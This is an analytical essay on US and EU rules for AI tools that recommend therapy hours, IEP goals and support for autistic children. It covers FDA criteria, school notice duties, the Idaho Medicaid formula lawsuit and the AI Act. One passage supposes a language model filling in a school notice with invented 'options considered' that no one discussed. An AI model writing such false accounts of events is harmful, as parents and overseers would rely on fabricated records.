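Suppose a company sells a tool that reads an intake form and displays "20 hours a week" for Owen. A SHAP chart beside the number shows the values from the toy formula: 10 hours for the average child, 6 more for his outbursts and 4 more for his language score.

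The tool meets the condition about images and signals as long as it uses only the form. It would probably fail if the company added a feature to detect hand-flapping in videos from his parents' phone, because the FDA counts pictures taken for other purposes as medical images once software analyses them for a medical purpose. The tool could also use a staff member's daily count of outbursts, because that count is not a signal from a sensor.

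Most of the form also qualifies as medical information, since clinicians routinely discuss a child's age, speech and self-care. But FDA expects well-understood and accepted sources to support an input's relevance to care. Developers often use a different standard and keep a feature because it improves the predictions. Forta's classifier, for example, used a parent's history of substance abuse. A company would need an accepted source, not just a high Shapley value, to show why that history should affect a child's hours.

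The advice condition is harder to meet, because "20 hours a week" is a specific treatment output. Researchers disagree about whether 15, 25 or 35 hours is best for a young autistic child, so the company could hardly argue that 20 is the only appropriate choice. Yet FDA's examples of software it will not regulate are more permissive than its wording. One assigns patients with chronic back pain to a single pathway, such as conservative treatment or referral to a surgical specialist. Another drafts treatment plans for people with cognitive impairment, and a professional must review, revise and finalise each plan. Clinicians could reasonably disagree in many of those cases too. The back-pain tool closely resembles a classifier that sorts children into focused and comprehensive ABA, so a company could cite it with some justification.

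The company could avoid the problem by ranking several options, say 20 hours, then 15, then 25, because FDA accepts a prioritised list as a recommendation. A ranked list might make little difference to the analyst. In the radiology trial by Spitzer and colleagues, doctors followed a wrong first entry on a list more often than a wrong single diagnosis.

### Whether a behaviour analyst is a health care professional

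If a behaviour analyst does not count as a health care professional, the tool fails both the advice and independent-review conditions. FDA's definition covers anyone whom a state, territory or "other governing body" has licensed, registered or certified to administer health care. It names physicians, psychologists, occupational therapists, speech-language pathologists and several others. It does not name behaviour analysts, but it ends with "any other practitioner or allied health professional", which could include them.

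Most US states license behaviour analysts, and a licensed analyst who treats autistic children very probably qualifies. Medicaid and private insurers pay for her work as health care. An analyst in a state without licensing has a weaker case, because her certificate comes from the Behavior Analyst Certification Board, a private organisation that may not be a "governing body". An analyst employed by a school may hold the same licence but would have to show that she was administering health care when she used the tool.

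FDA could settle this by adding two words to its list. Until then, a careful company would restrict the tool to licensed clinicians and say so in its labelling. It should also check that they can use the information it supplies, since FDA's examples of software that passes the test assume that the professional has enough time and training to assess the evidence. For example, an analyst with excellent training in measuring behaviour may not know what a Shapley value is.

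### What a ranked list lets her check

The SHAP chart provides only part of what FDA recommends for independent review. The last column below uses Forta's published figures to show what else a similar tool's labelling might have to include.

| FDA's recommendation | What the chart gives | What the analyst would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and patients | Nothing | The tool predicts past prescriptions, for patients aged 1 to 50 |
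| Inputs | The leading features | All 30 features and how staff should score them |
| General approach | How far each feature moved the output | The model learned from hours that analysts prescribed and insurers authorised |
| Data | Nothing | 359 patients of one provider |
| Validation | Nothing | Correct for 57 of 71 patients; 10 of 25 "comprehensive" predictions wrong |
| This child | Owen's answers and their credit | Which questions his parents left blank |

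The chart would correct one fault in FDA's mammogram example, where the clinician could not tell which variables had influenced the recommendation. The other faults would remain, so a chart alone is not enough. A company that published everything in the last column might well meet the condition as FDA has written it.

That result is uncomfortable because "the basis" of a recommendation can mean either how the software produced the number or why the number is right for the child. FDA accepts machine learning as a general approach and does not require developers to train the model on children's outcomes. A tool that predicts prescriptions could therefore describe its basis fully and accurately without any evidence that 20 hours would help Owen. The depression example suggests a stricter reading, since FDA wants the clinician to see the studies behind a ranking. But that tool drew its recommendations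 from studies, and there are no studies behind the hours tool's recommendations for a clinician to see.

The chart lets Owen's analyst check the inputs against his file. If the figure of six outbursts a day comes entirely from the week his sister was born, the analyst has good grounds to reject the recommendation. But she can't determine from the file whether six outbursts a day should add six hours.

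Other explanations fit the condition better. FDA says clinicians benefit from seeing how a patient's details match a guideline's criteria. The communication rule from the 2014 trial by Kasari and colleagues could easily be presented that way, with the published study attached. FDA also accepts a lung-disease tool that compares a patient with people of similar age, severity and background in the tool's database. A display of children similar to Owen could follow that model, though it would still need evidence about what happened to those children.

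This test would be harder to meet for a language model that drafts an ABA plan. The company could disclose which model it used and how it tested the drafts, but the model's stated reasons may not reflect how it produced the plan, so the analyst would need exact citations from the child's records to check it.

### The disclosure rule for health records

Another federal rule has required disclosure directly. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a certification programme for health-records software. Since January 2025, certified software that supplies a predictive tool has had to give users access to 31 facts about the tool, known as source attributes. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog essay, lists what they cover: who built and funded the tool, its purpose and known risks, the data it learned from, how well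 it performs, and how the developer will maintain and monitor it. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

In December 2025, ONC proposed dropping these requirements as part of a plan to remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). The final rule removes only 14 criteria, but it still drops both the source attributes and the risk-management duties for predictive tools, as Pennic confirms in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026). The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a Government Accountability Office report to Congress.

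ONC's reasons for the removal were that clinicians rarely opened this information during care, compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. Most public comments opposed the removal. Nonalgorithmic agrees that few clinicians read the attributes at the bedside, but argues that the real readers were the hospital staff who buy software and monitor its safety.

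That seems right for Owen's hours too. His analyst would not look up the training data before each appointment, but somebody at her clinic should have done so once, before buying the tool. They could have learned from one line in the attributes that it was trained on prescriptions. ONC's reliance on FDA is also partly circular, because software that meets the four conditions is outside FDA's device rules. Nonalgorithmic slightly overstates the gap, though, when it says that only the discrimination rule still applies to such tools. A company still has to make independent review possible to qualify for the exclusion, and FDA's recommendations cover much of the same information, but not who funded the tool or how the developer will monitor it after sale.

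The rule probably never covered much ABA software. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) notes that certification is voluntary, and DLA Piper's *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023) says the requirements did not apply to providers that build software for their own use and do not offer it to others. A provider like Forta could have used its own classifier in its own clinics without publishing any of the attributes. ABA clinics that buy a tool can follow Nonalgorithmic's advice to hospitals, which is to write the 31 attributes into the contract and ask for them again whenever the model changes.

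### What the profession expects of the analyst

Neither federal rule covers what Owen's analyst should do with a recommendation. Her professional duties come mainly from the Behavior Analyst Certification Board's ethics code, which took effect in January 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The code has no separate section on AI, but its general duties apply whatever tools she uses.

She is accountable for her professional services and must correct her mistakes, putting the client's interest first. She must work within her competence. She must base her interventions on assessment results and scientific evidence, and consider their risks and benefits and the client's and family's preferences. She must also obtain informed consent and protect confidential records, and she should argue for the amount of service that the client's goals require.

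A predicted number of hours is neither an assessment result nor scientific evidence about treatment. If an insurer or Owen's mother asks why he has 20 hours, the code does not allow his analyst to answer only that the software recommended it. The analyst needs reasons that would hold without the software. Because the research on hours is divided, the code allows two analysts to reach different numbers, provided that each has considered this particular child.

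The duty of competence doesn't require her to know how to train a model, but she should understand what this one predicts, whether it was tested on children of Owen's age and how often it is wrong. If the company won't tell her, she has a good professional reason not to use it. The duty of confidentiality should stop her from pasting Owen's file into a public chatbot to get a second opinion. Informed consent most naturally means telling his parents that software proposed the number, because they may want to ask how she checked it.

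### Who answers for a reviewed recommendation

Federal law and professional ethics both leave the final decision with the analyst. The Federation of American Hospitals (FAH, 2020) extended this principle in its comments on an earlier draft of FDA's guidance, arguing that as long as a human makes the decision, software only recommends, however strongly it steers that human. On that view, FDA has no reason to distinguish between a tool that informs a clinician and one that drives her choice.

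There is a good case that this protects the child. Owen's analyst knows things that aren't on any intake form, for instance that he falls asleep by four o'clock and that his outbursts fell by half after his teacher introduced the two-minute warning. She has a duty to him personally, and a licensing board can discipline her if she neglects it. His parents can also question her, and she can change the plan that afternoon.

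Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, offers some evidence that human reviewers change outcomes. Six companies are running a trial of AI for approving treatment requests in advance. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62 per cent of requests, rising to 84 per cent after human clinical review. Reviewers therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not, or 58 per cent. Without them, many patients might have gone without treatment that a clinician considered justified.

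The figures do not show who was right, or how many of the AI's 62 approvals a reviewer would have refused. This missing information matters more in ABA, where the provider earns money from the hours it recommends, so a reviewer's employer may not want to find errors that favour more therapy.

The opposing argument is that review lets the company keep control while the analyst takes the blame. The company chose the training data, the label and the cut-off, knows how the tool performed for other children, and can change the model overnight. The analyst sees one recommendation at a time, perhaps with 15 other renewals due that week. If Owen does badly on 20 hours, the company can point to the instruction in its labelling to use her own judgement. The certification board can discipline her but has no authority over the company.

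More disclosure could make this worse, because the company can later say she knew about every limitation it listed. The independent-review condition encourages this arrangement, since a company that gives the analyst enough information can avoid the device rules, including FDA's examination of whether the tool works. Courts may still hold a company responsible for a defective product, but a family would have to sue and show that the hours caused the harm, which would be very difficult when the child might have struggled on any schedule.

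Both arguments are partly right, and which one applies depends on what the analyst can check. It is fair to hold her responsible for the six outbursts, because she can look them up and knows what caused them. She should also answer for whether 20 hours suits Owen's week. The company, not the analyst, should answer for the 1.5 hours that the formula adds for each outburst and for a bias that appears only across hundreds of children, because only the company can test those. A clinic can write this division into its contract before anyone uses the tool.

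The analyst also needs the power to refuse a recommendation. If a clinic makes her write a justification when she departs from the software but not when she agrees with it, accepting is easier. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to record every output that staff reverse and how long each review took. A clinic could do the same for therapy hours. However, if analysts accept 98 of 100 recommendations, the tool may be very good or the analysts may have stopped looking. Adding a few invented cases with known errors, such as a child whose outbursts were entered twice, would help to tell which.

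## The reasons US schools and agencies owe to families

Owen's parents have a right to reasons under the Individuals with Disabilities Education Act (IDEA), the federal law behind the IEP. The school has to justify what it proposes, whether a teacher or a language model wrote the first draft. The parents cannot invoke the medical-device test, which concerns what a company tells a clinician. State agencies that pay for disability services also owe reasons, under the Constitution's guarantee of due process. A long lawsuit in Idaho shows what due process can involve when a formula sets the amount.

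### Endrew F. and progress that suits the child

The leading case on what an IEP must achieve, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Endrew F. v. Douglas County School District RE–1* (2017), concerned an autistic boy who attended public school in Douglas County, Colorado, from preschool to fourth grade. His teachers found him funny and kind to his friends, but he screamed in class, climbed over furniture and other pupils, and sometimes ran away. He was also terrified of flies, spills and public toilets. His parents complained that each year's plan largely repeated the previous year's goals.

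In April 2010 the district offered a fifth-grade plan that his parents thought was much like the earlier ones, so they moved him to a private school for autistic children. That school wrote a behaviour plan with a strategy for each of his most serious problems and set more demanding academic goals. His behaviour improved within months. The district's next plan took much the same approach to his behaviour as before, and his parents asked to be reimbursed for the private school tuition.

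Endrew's parents lost at three levels. The appeals court required only that the benefit be more than trivial. In March 2017 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that test. It held that a school must offer a plan reasonably calculated to enable "progress appropriate in light of the child's circumstances". For a child who can follow the ordinary curriculum, that usually means passing and moving up a grade each year. Other children may have different goals, but these must be ambitious for them. The Court also rejected the parents' more generous standard, which would have required opportunities substantially equal to those of other children. It sent the case back without deciding whether Endrew's plan was good enough.

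Parts of the 2017 opinion apply well to chatbots, although it was not written with them in mind. The Court wrote that an IEP "is not a form document" and that a team should write one only after considering what the child can do now and how much the child could progress. A language model given last year's IEP can easily repeat the old goals, which is what Endrew's parents objected to. It would also reword them, so a parent comparing the two plans might not notice the repetition.

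The Court told judges not to replace a school's educational policy with their own, but it based this deference on "the application of expertise and the exercise of judgment by school authorities". By the time a dispute reaches court, judges may expect the school to give a "cogent and responsive explanation" of why its plan meets the standard. "Responsive" presumably means the explanation must address what the parents said. Owen's mother, for example, wrote in her letter that he flaps when he is happy, and the school would not be responding to her if it wrote only about the importance of group time.

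The Court asks whether a plan is reasonable, regardless of who wrote it. If Owen's teacher took the "more time" card from a chatbot's draft, checked it against the behaviour log and can defend it, she has used her judgement. But if she can't explain why the plan includes the still-hands goal, a judge has much less reason to defer to her. This is an inference from the opinion's wording, and courts have yet to work out how the opinion applies to AI drafts.

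### What a written notice must contain

Few families reach a judge, but a duty called prior written notice applies long before that. The eCFR's *Prior notice by the public agency; content of notice* requires the school to write to the parents a reasonable time before it starts or changes a child's evaluation, placement or special education services. The school must also write when it refuses to do either. If Owen's parents ask for a third weekly speech session and the school says no, it must give them its reasons in writing.

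In the notice, the school must describe the action it proposes or refuses and explain why. It must describe every evaluation procedure, assessment, record or report it based its decision on. It must also describe the other options the IEP team considered, the reasons for rejecting them, and any other relevant factors. Finally, it must state that the parents have legal protections and list places where they can get help understanding the rules.

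The school must write the notice in language the general public can understand, and in the parents' native language unless that is clearly not feasible. The same rule applies to other ways parents communicate, and the Center for Parent Information and Resources gives Braille and large print as examples. If the parents' language has no written form, the school must arrange an oral translation, make sure the parents understand it, and keep written evidence that it did both.

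The Center for Democracy and Technology has suggested that AI could make the wording of IEPs clearer for parents, according to Government Technology. Using a chatbot to put a team's reasons into plain Spanish is much safer than using it to supply the reasons, though a Spanish speaker should still check the result.

### A notice for Owen

Suppose that a language model drafted four goals for Owen's IEP. At the meeting, the team dropped the one about tolerating loud noise and kept the other three. Here is how far his school could get with an honest notice:

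| Required item | What the team can write | What it cannot write |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Add three goals: asking for more time with a card, joining a classmate's game for five minutes, and keeping his hands still for ten minutes of group time | Nothing missing |
| Why | He screams when train play ends and has no other way to ask for more; he watches other children play but does not join in | Why he should stop flapping |
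| Records used | Behaviour log; preschool report, now nine months old | Any record that flapping hurts him or keeps him from taking part |
| Legal protections | Standard wording | Nothing missing |
| Where to get help | Contact details for the state's parent centre | Nothing missing |
| Options rejected | The noise goal, because nobody has reported a problem with noise | Any alternative to the still-hands goal, because nobody discussed one |
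| Other factors | His mother's letter about the flapping | Why the goal should go ahead despite her letter |

Every gap concerns the still-hands goal. The team could fill them by observing Owen in group time and finding out whether flapping causes him any trouble. Or it could drop the goal and list it in the row for rejected options, with a good reason for rejecting it. The noise goal shows that an AI draft can help with that row, since it gives the team a specific proposal to reject.

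The rule doesn't mention AI, and it is unclear whether the draft belongs among the records. The behaviour log is the basis for the card goal, and the draft adds nothing because it isn't evidence about Owen. But if the team kept the still-hands goal only because it was in the draft, then the draft was the basis. An accurate notice would have to tell the parent so, which few schools would want to do.

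More likely, the language model will write the notice too. The Ohio Department of Education and Workforce's *Students with Disabilities* includes prior written notices among the documents for which districts should define how staff may use AI. A model asked to complete Owen's notice could easily write something like "the team considered a change of seating but felt that direct teaching would be more effective". That would be a false statement about a meeting that Owen's parents attended, which is worse than an unfaithful account of how the model chose the goal.

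A school can write "based on team discussion" in the second row of the notice and "none" in the sixth, and nothing happens unless the parents object. Each notice also covers only one child, so it would not reveal that a tool writes harsher behaviour plans for children with some names than for others. Still, the notice calls for the reasons that help parents most, and a team that fills it in honestly will see when it has no reasons to give.

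### Deciding before the meeting

The Supreme Court has described the IEP process as one in which parents and school staff fully air their opinions, and the parents' input informs the plan along with the staff's expertise. If the school has made up its mind before the meeting, which lawyers call predetermination, the IEP can be unlawful even if the parents attended and spoke.

In *Deal v. Hamilton County Board of Education* (2004), a well-known example, the parents of an autistic boy in Tennessee wanted the school district to pay for intensive ABA. A federal appeals court found that the district had in effect decided against such programmes in advance, whatever the evidence about the boy.

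Federal rules still allow school staff to work out a proposal before the meeting. Bringing a draft is not predetermination as long as the parents can still change it, whether a teacher or an AI tool wrote it. If Owen's mother explains the flapping and the teacher replies that the goal came from the district's system and has to stay, the school has a problem. A tool that offers only the services the district already provides could cause the same problem less visibly, because the team would never see the options the tool had left out.

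A polished draft can also discourage parents from speaking up. Twelve pages of finished prose look final, even with "draft" printed at the top, and parents who are unsure of themselves may conclude that they are only expected to sign. Foo Law Lab's proposal that the tools produce a bulleted outline would help, and so would sending the draft home a week early.

The software's records might matter in a dispute. If a log shows that a model wrote the list of "options considered" the day before the meeting, Owen's parents would have strong evidence that nobody considered those options at the meeting.

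### State guidance and the first disputes

States have said little about any of this. Education Week (2025) found that only Ohio and Tennessee required districts to adopt an AI policy. Thirty-three states had guidance on AI in schools, but it dealt mostly with students' use of AI rather than teachers'. Georgia was one of the few to mention IEPs. In January 2025, it advised educators not to use AI for "high stakes" purposes, including IEPs, because saving time at the expense of the human element can lead to mistrust.

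Georgia's reason is that parents may feel a machine-written goal has nothing to do with their child. That is a fair worry, but it is a weak argument against a teacher who uses a draft carefully and can explain every goal in it. More than half of special education teachers already use AI for these plans, so advising them not to may mainly lead them to keep quiet about it. Ohio has districts define the permitted uses, which seems more practical. *Artificial Intelligence and Individualized Education Programs* (Douglas), a February 2026 letter to Illinois districts, reminds them of their existing IEP duties when they use AI and refers them to federal material on avoiding discriminatory uses.

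PEATC's *Artificial Intelligence in Special Education* (2026), a handout from a parent training centre in Virginia, suggests that parents ask how the school checks AI-generated information for errors and bias, and whether it has trained its staff in the rules. Families can also say how they would like AI to be used in developing their child's IEP. A companion guide, PEATC's *Using Artificial Intelligence as a Tool* (2026), says that AI-generated goals must never replace the team's duty to design individual goals from data. The most useful question for Owen's parents would probably be which of his goals were in the software's draft and what the school changed.

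Court rulings on AI in special education are very scarce. Zirkel (2026), in *Special Education Legal Alert*, describes *Wilkes v. Canyons*, a federal decision in Utah from May 2026, as the "initial appearance of AI" in special education litigation. The case concerned an autistic pupil whose progress had stalled in grades 3 to 5 and whose parents objected to the IEP team's decision when he moved to middle school. AI can enter a lawsuit through, for example, a parent's research or a lawyer's brief, so Zirkel's description does not establish that a judge has ruled on a plan written by a language model.

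So far, the more visible change is on the parents' side. Special education complaints are increasing, and some educators suspect that chatbots are helping more families write them. Arundel (2026), in *What is AI's role in the special education dispute resolution process?*, calls the evidence "more anecdotal than empirical". The concern led CADRE, a federally funded centre for resolving such disputes, to publish *A Parent's Guide to Using AI for Advocacy in Special Education* (2026). The guide describes AI as a powerful support for parents, but warns that it makes mistakes about special education and that parents need to protect their child's privacy.

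Kennedy Krieger Institute's *Artificial Intelligence and the IEP Process* is more cautious, describing chatbots that misread the law or cite the laws of the wrong state, and meetings that turn hostile when parents rely on the answers. Parents can reduce the risk of relying on a wrong answer by using chatbots for tasks that are easy to check. Owen's mother could remove his name from the school's notice, paste the notice into a chatbot and ask which of the seven required items are missing. She could then compare the answer with the rule, which fits on one page. Asking for court cases that support her is much riskier unless she looks up each one.

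### A budget formula for disabled adults

The Idaho case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, proceeded differently because a formula, rather than a team, made the decision. The plaintiffs were adults with developmental disabilities, including autism, Down's syndrome and severe epilepsy. They qualified for institutional care but lived at home or in the community with support from a Medicaid programme that served about 3,600 people. No school was involved, but a state Medicaid agency that used software to set children's therapy hours would face much the same legal questions.

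Each year Idaho's health department gave every participant a budget, and the services in that person's plan had to fit within it. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes how the department calculated the budget. An assessor visited, spoke to the person and a relative or guardian, and ticked boxes on a six-page form. For toileting, the choices were independent, supervision, assistance or total support. Software then started with a fixed sum, called the constant, and added or subtracted a dollar amount for each answer.

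For one plaintiff, known as K.C., the 2011–12 calculation began like this:

$24,476.75 (constant) − $3,190.68 (age) + $8,881.87 (living situation) = $30,167.94

Other additions and subtractions followed. The formula has the same form as the toy formula for Owen's hours and is far simpler than Forta's hundred trees. Anyone with a calculator could have checked it, but one of the plaintiffs' lawyers told Courthouse News that the state had refused to show it to anyone until they sued. The ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group that represents the plaintiffs, says on its *K.W. v. Armstrong* page that the department called its reasons for the cuts "trade secrets".

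The department built the formula from 3,512 participants' records for 2009 and 2010, but most were unusable. It discarded about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Hundreds of others had identity numbers that matched nothing in its systems, and one record listed a budget of $24 million. The statistical software could use only 733 records. The court says that errors and gaps removed 66 per cent of the original sample, but that figure fits only the records left after the department discarded the first 1,300 or so. The loss from all 3,512 was 79 per cent. One region was substantially under-represented in the remaining records.

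The records included what Medicaid had paid for each person, so the formula apparently learned to predict past spending rather than need, just as Forta's classifier learned to predict past prescriptions.

The department estimated that the formula would give 10 to 15 per cent of participants too little. It pointed out that the average participant used less than the full budget, but the judge noted that hundreds of people could still have serious shortfalls. When staff still reviewed the formula's figures on request, they raised 62 per cent of the budgets they reconsidered. That rate can't be applied to all budgets, because the people who ask for a review are those with most reason to complain, but it is still a poor record. The department had since abolished that review, and it had never checked how many people were getting too little. One of its managers testified that lawyers had advised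 against testing or improving the formula during the lawsuit.

### Why an itemised bill did not explain the cut

In July 2011 the department changed the formula's constant, its variables and their weights, and many budgets fell. ACLU of Idaho's *Class Action Complaint* alleges cuts of up to 42 per cent. According to a case summary by Midpage, the notices gave the new amount without explaining why it was lower. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that the notices were inadequate because people need enough detail to prepare a response.

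According to the district court, the notice came with copies of the completed form and the calculation. A participant could therefore see how the software had built up this year's figure, much as with a SHAP chart, but not why the figure had gone down.

Suppose a man's budget last year was $31,000, made up of a constant of $25,000 and $6,000 because he needed assistance with toileting. This year it is $26,000, made up of a constant of $23,000 and $3,000 for supervision with toileting. The assessor now thinks he needs less help, and the state has cut the constant by $2,000 and every toileting amount by $1,000. If he proves the assessor wrong, he gets back $2,000. The other $3,000 of the cut came from the new formula, but he couldn't tell that from this year's calculation alone.

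The department proposed three versions of a new notice, and the court rejected them all. The last was close to acceptable. It had a box for the assessor to tick if she had "observed or verified" a change in the person's abilities. That was enough if she had seen the change herself, for example by watching him get dressed. But if she had taken the information from someone else, he would not know whom or what to challenge. The judge suggested separating "observed" from "verified" and requiring a written explanation whenever the assessor relied on another source. Both sides agreed that the notice did not have to include the evidence itself.

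This suggests that any explanation of hours given to Owen's family should include what changed since the last recommendation. If his recommended hours drop from 20 to 14, his parents need to know whether the change was in Owen or in the software, and a list of this year's reasons may not show that.

### What the court ordered, and ten years of delay

A partial settlement, which the court provisionally approved in March 2016, gave participants and the public the right to inspect and copy the state's methods and models for setting budgets. The judge still had to decide on access to the assessment booklet, about 20 pages of questions whose scores fed into the budget formula. Because the publisher held the copyright and feared losing money, the state let people look at the booklet but not copy it or use it in appeals.

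American courts decide what due process requires by weighing the person's interest, the burden on the government, and the risk of a wrong decision along with the value of further safeguards. In this case, a few points on the booklet could change a budget by thousands of dollars, and assessors copied scores by hand from page to page. A person who couldn't produce the booklet at a hearing had no way to prove a mistake in it. The judge concluded that the need to prove such mistakes mattered more than the publisher's sales, which a court order limiting further copying could protect.

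He also held that the formula was so unreliable that using it violated due process. Publishing it would therefore not have been enough. He gave the department 90 days to submit four plans:

- to let people see the relevant parts of the booklet and use them in an appeal;
- to make sure that everyone had a suitable person to help before the state confirmed a cut;
- to define the "health and safety" need that a person had to prove to get more money, which nobody had written down;
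- to improve the formula and test it regularly.

Having someone to help with an appeal may have mattered as much to participants as any disclosure. The department assumed that relatives, guardians or service coordinators would handle appeals, but 859 participants had no guardian and did not live with a close relative. One coordinator testified that most of her clients could not read the notice. Disclosing the formula would do little for such participants unless someone else had time to go through it.

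The plaintiffs won only some of their claims. The judge rejected their claim that any budget limit discriminated against them, and he declined to rule that every cut would put them at risk of having to enter an institution.

In ACLU of Idaho's *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2016), the state agreed to replace the formula, with a target of two years. It chose the Supports Intensity Scale, an assessment that a working group including the plaintiffs' lawyers had helped to evaluate. When the lawyers then asked for the user's manual, the organisation that had created the assessment refused to release it. *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit* (Lutz, 2023) reports that the state had to disclose the manual to people who requested it for an appeal, or find another supplier. The judge said that setting budgets with the assessment while hiding its manual "defies logic", according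 to ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025).

The supplier stopped working with Idaho, and the state had to start again. By then it had missed a June 2022 court deadline. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025), the judge held the department in contempt, though he called it a close question. He faulted the department mainly for postponing the new system on its own instead of asking him for more time. He did not blame it for choosing the assessment, since nobody had foreseen the dispute over the manual. After thirteen years on the case, he remarked that federal courts "aren't at their best" when supervising settlements of this kind.

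The case is not over. The Idaho Department of Health and Welfare lists a final recommendation for an assessment tool in February 2026 and a pilot in October. Until a new system is in place, participants keep the highest budget they have had since July 2011, according to the department's *About the KW Lawsuit*. That protection has probably helped them more than any notice has. Because of it, there is no evidence yet from the lawsuit on whether a formula that everyone can inspect produces better budgets.

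### Reasons for a plan and access to a formula

Idaho had to disclose its formula because the formula determined the outcome. A language model's draft of Owen's plan has no force until the IEP team adopts it, so his school has to give the team's reasons for the plan. Those reasons must be true of Owen, but they don't have to match whatever led the model to suggest the goal.

Idaho had no such team. The software calculated the budget, people had to plan within it, and a hearing officer could send a decision back but could not change the amount. Nobody had judged that K.C. should get $3,190.68 less because of her age, so no official could give his own reason for the reduction. She could learn what had happened only from an accurate account of the calculation.

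Each duty gives families information that the other doesn't. The formula shows that age lowered K.C.'s budget, but not why someone of her age should need less support. In its notice, the school should explain why a goal suits Owen, but the notice won't show how the software treats other children. The Idaho judge partly addressed these gaps by ordering regular tests of the formula. The notice rule doesn't require similar tests of software that drafts IEPs.

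For Owen's parents, the nearest thing to an open formula would be the log of drafts and edits that Coleman and Waterfield propose, along with the instructions the teacher typed and the records she attached. Publishing a language model's billions of weights would not help them.

The two kinds of case can overlap. Suppose a state Medicaid agency used a classifier like Forta's to cap ABA hours, and its reviewers never went above the cap. The software would be making the decision, whatever the agency called it, and a family could argue from the Idaho rulings that it was entitled to see the model, its test results and the intake form's scoring rules. Courts in other states would not have to agree. Due process binds only the government, so a private clinic using the same classifier to plan Owen's hours would owe his parents nothing under this argument.

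Before signing a contract for an assessment, a public agency can ask whether the supplier will let families see the manual and scoring rules in an appeal. Idaho did not ask, and its choice of assessment fell through because the supplier would not allow this.

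## European rights to an explanation

Suppose Owen's family moves to a country in the European Union (EU) before he starts school. Two EU laws may entitle his parents to an explanation. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, with the heaviest duties for those it classifies as high-risk. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data, including automated decisions about people. Even if Owen's school and clinic used the same model to recommend how much help he needs, his parents would have different rights in each place.

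### Which school tools are high-risk

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the amended text, in which two entries matter most for Owen. One covers systems that evaluate learning outcomes, "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process". The other covers systems that assess the level of education a person will receive or be able to access.

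The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the first entry narrowly. They classify a tool as high-risk if its evaluation counts towards a grade or qualification, but not if it only adjusts the difficulty of exercises as the pupil works. This reading favours software companies, since the Act explicitly mentions steering the learning process, and a court could disagree. The draft interprets the second entry more broadly, to include software that recommends extra reading support for a pupil with dyslexia.

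Most of the tools in this table come from *Education and vocational training*, a European Commission page of examples. The first row adapts an example about school admissions.

| Tool | What it would do for Owen | Status under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| File organiser | Index, search and translate his records | Exempt |
| Question generator | Suggest what staff should ask when they assess his readiness | Exempt |
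| Learning companion | Adjust the pace and format of lessons and suggest breaks | Not high-risk |
| Special-education classifier | Recommend a placement and a level of support | High-risk |

The Commission's education examples don't include a language model that drafts a support plan. A draft that recommended a special class, or 15 hours a week with an assistant, would serve much the same purpose as the classifier. A draft that only suggested the "more time" card and the still-hands goal would be closer to the learning companion. In that case, the AI Act might not entitle Owen's parents to an explanation of the still-hands goal, even though it is the part of his plan that most needs a reason.

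The classification depends on what a product's maker intends it to do, so an ordinary chatbot is not high-risk just because a teacher asks it about Owen. But if a school adopts a general chatbot to recommend placements, the school changes the product's purpose. Under Article 25 of the Act, the school could then take on the maker's duties.

### The exemption for preparatory tasks

A company can exempt a listed system that does not materially influence decisions, for instance because it performs only a preparatory task. The European Commission gives indexing and searching as examples of such tasks. A preparatory system may also give the person who decides general background, such as the legal rules on support, but not a "specific recommendation or evaluation of the case". A company therefore could not exempt a tool that proposes 15 hours of support for Owen by calling the proposal a draft.

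The exemption also does not apply if the system profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate or predict things about them, such as their health or behaviour. A tool that recommends support for a particular child will nearly always do this. The company decides for itself whether the exemption applies, but it must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database.

The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so adding a human reviewer does not change a system's classification. In the United States, by contrast, software can fall outside the device rules if it lets a clinician review the basis of its recommendation.

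### What the teacher and the parents receive

Article 13 requires the company to give the school instructions that help staff interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy and its known risks. Where appropriate, they must also describe the training data and how well the system works for particular groups. Owen's teacher might learn that the tool was trained on earlier placement decisions and performs poorly for children who speak little. Article 13 does not require Shapley values or any other specific type of explanation.

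Under Article 14, the company must design the system so that a person can oversee it effectively. That person must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stay aware of automation bias, the Act's term for over-reliance. The trial in Pakistan with doctors trained to use AI suggests that awareness may not be enough to prevent over-reliance. Under Article 26, the school must assign this oversight to someone with the necessary competence, training and authority.

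These articles mainly help the school. It must also tell Owen's parents that it is using a high-risk system to help make decisions about him, and the parents can then ask for an explanation under Article 86. The text, in the European Commission's *Article 86*, sets these conditions:

- the school took a decision on the basis of output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III;
- the decision has legal effects on Owen or affects him about as significantly;
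- his parents, acting for him, consider that it harms his health, safety or fundamental rights;
- no other EU law already gives them this right.

The school must then explain the role of the AI system in the decision and the decision's "main elements". Article 86 applies even if a teacher made the final decision.

Suppose the school places Owen in a special class and his parents object. An honest explanation might be that the software recommended the special class, while the head of learning support observed him twice and preferred an ordinary class with an assistant. She then accepted the recommendation because no assistant was available until January. This explanation would help his parents far more than a ranking of features, because they could challenge the lack of an assistant.

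A school could also write that "the software supported the team's professional judgement". This barely describes the software's role, so it should not count as a "clear and meaningful" explanation, but Article 86 does not define that phrase. The school may be unable to say much more if the company's instructions were vague.

### The same model in a clinic

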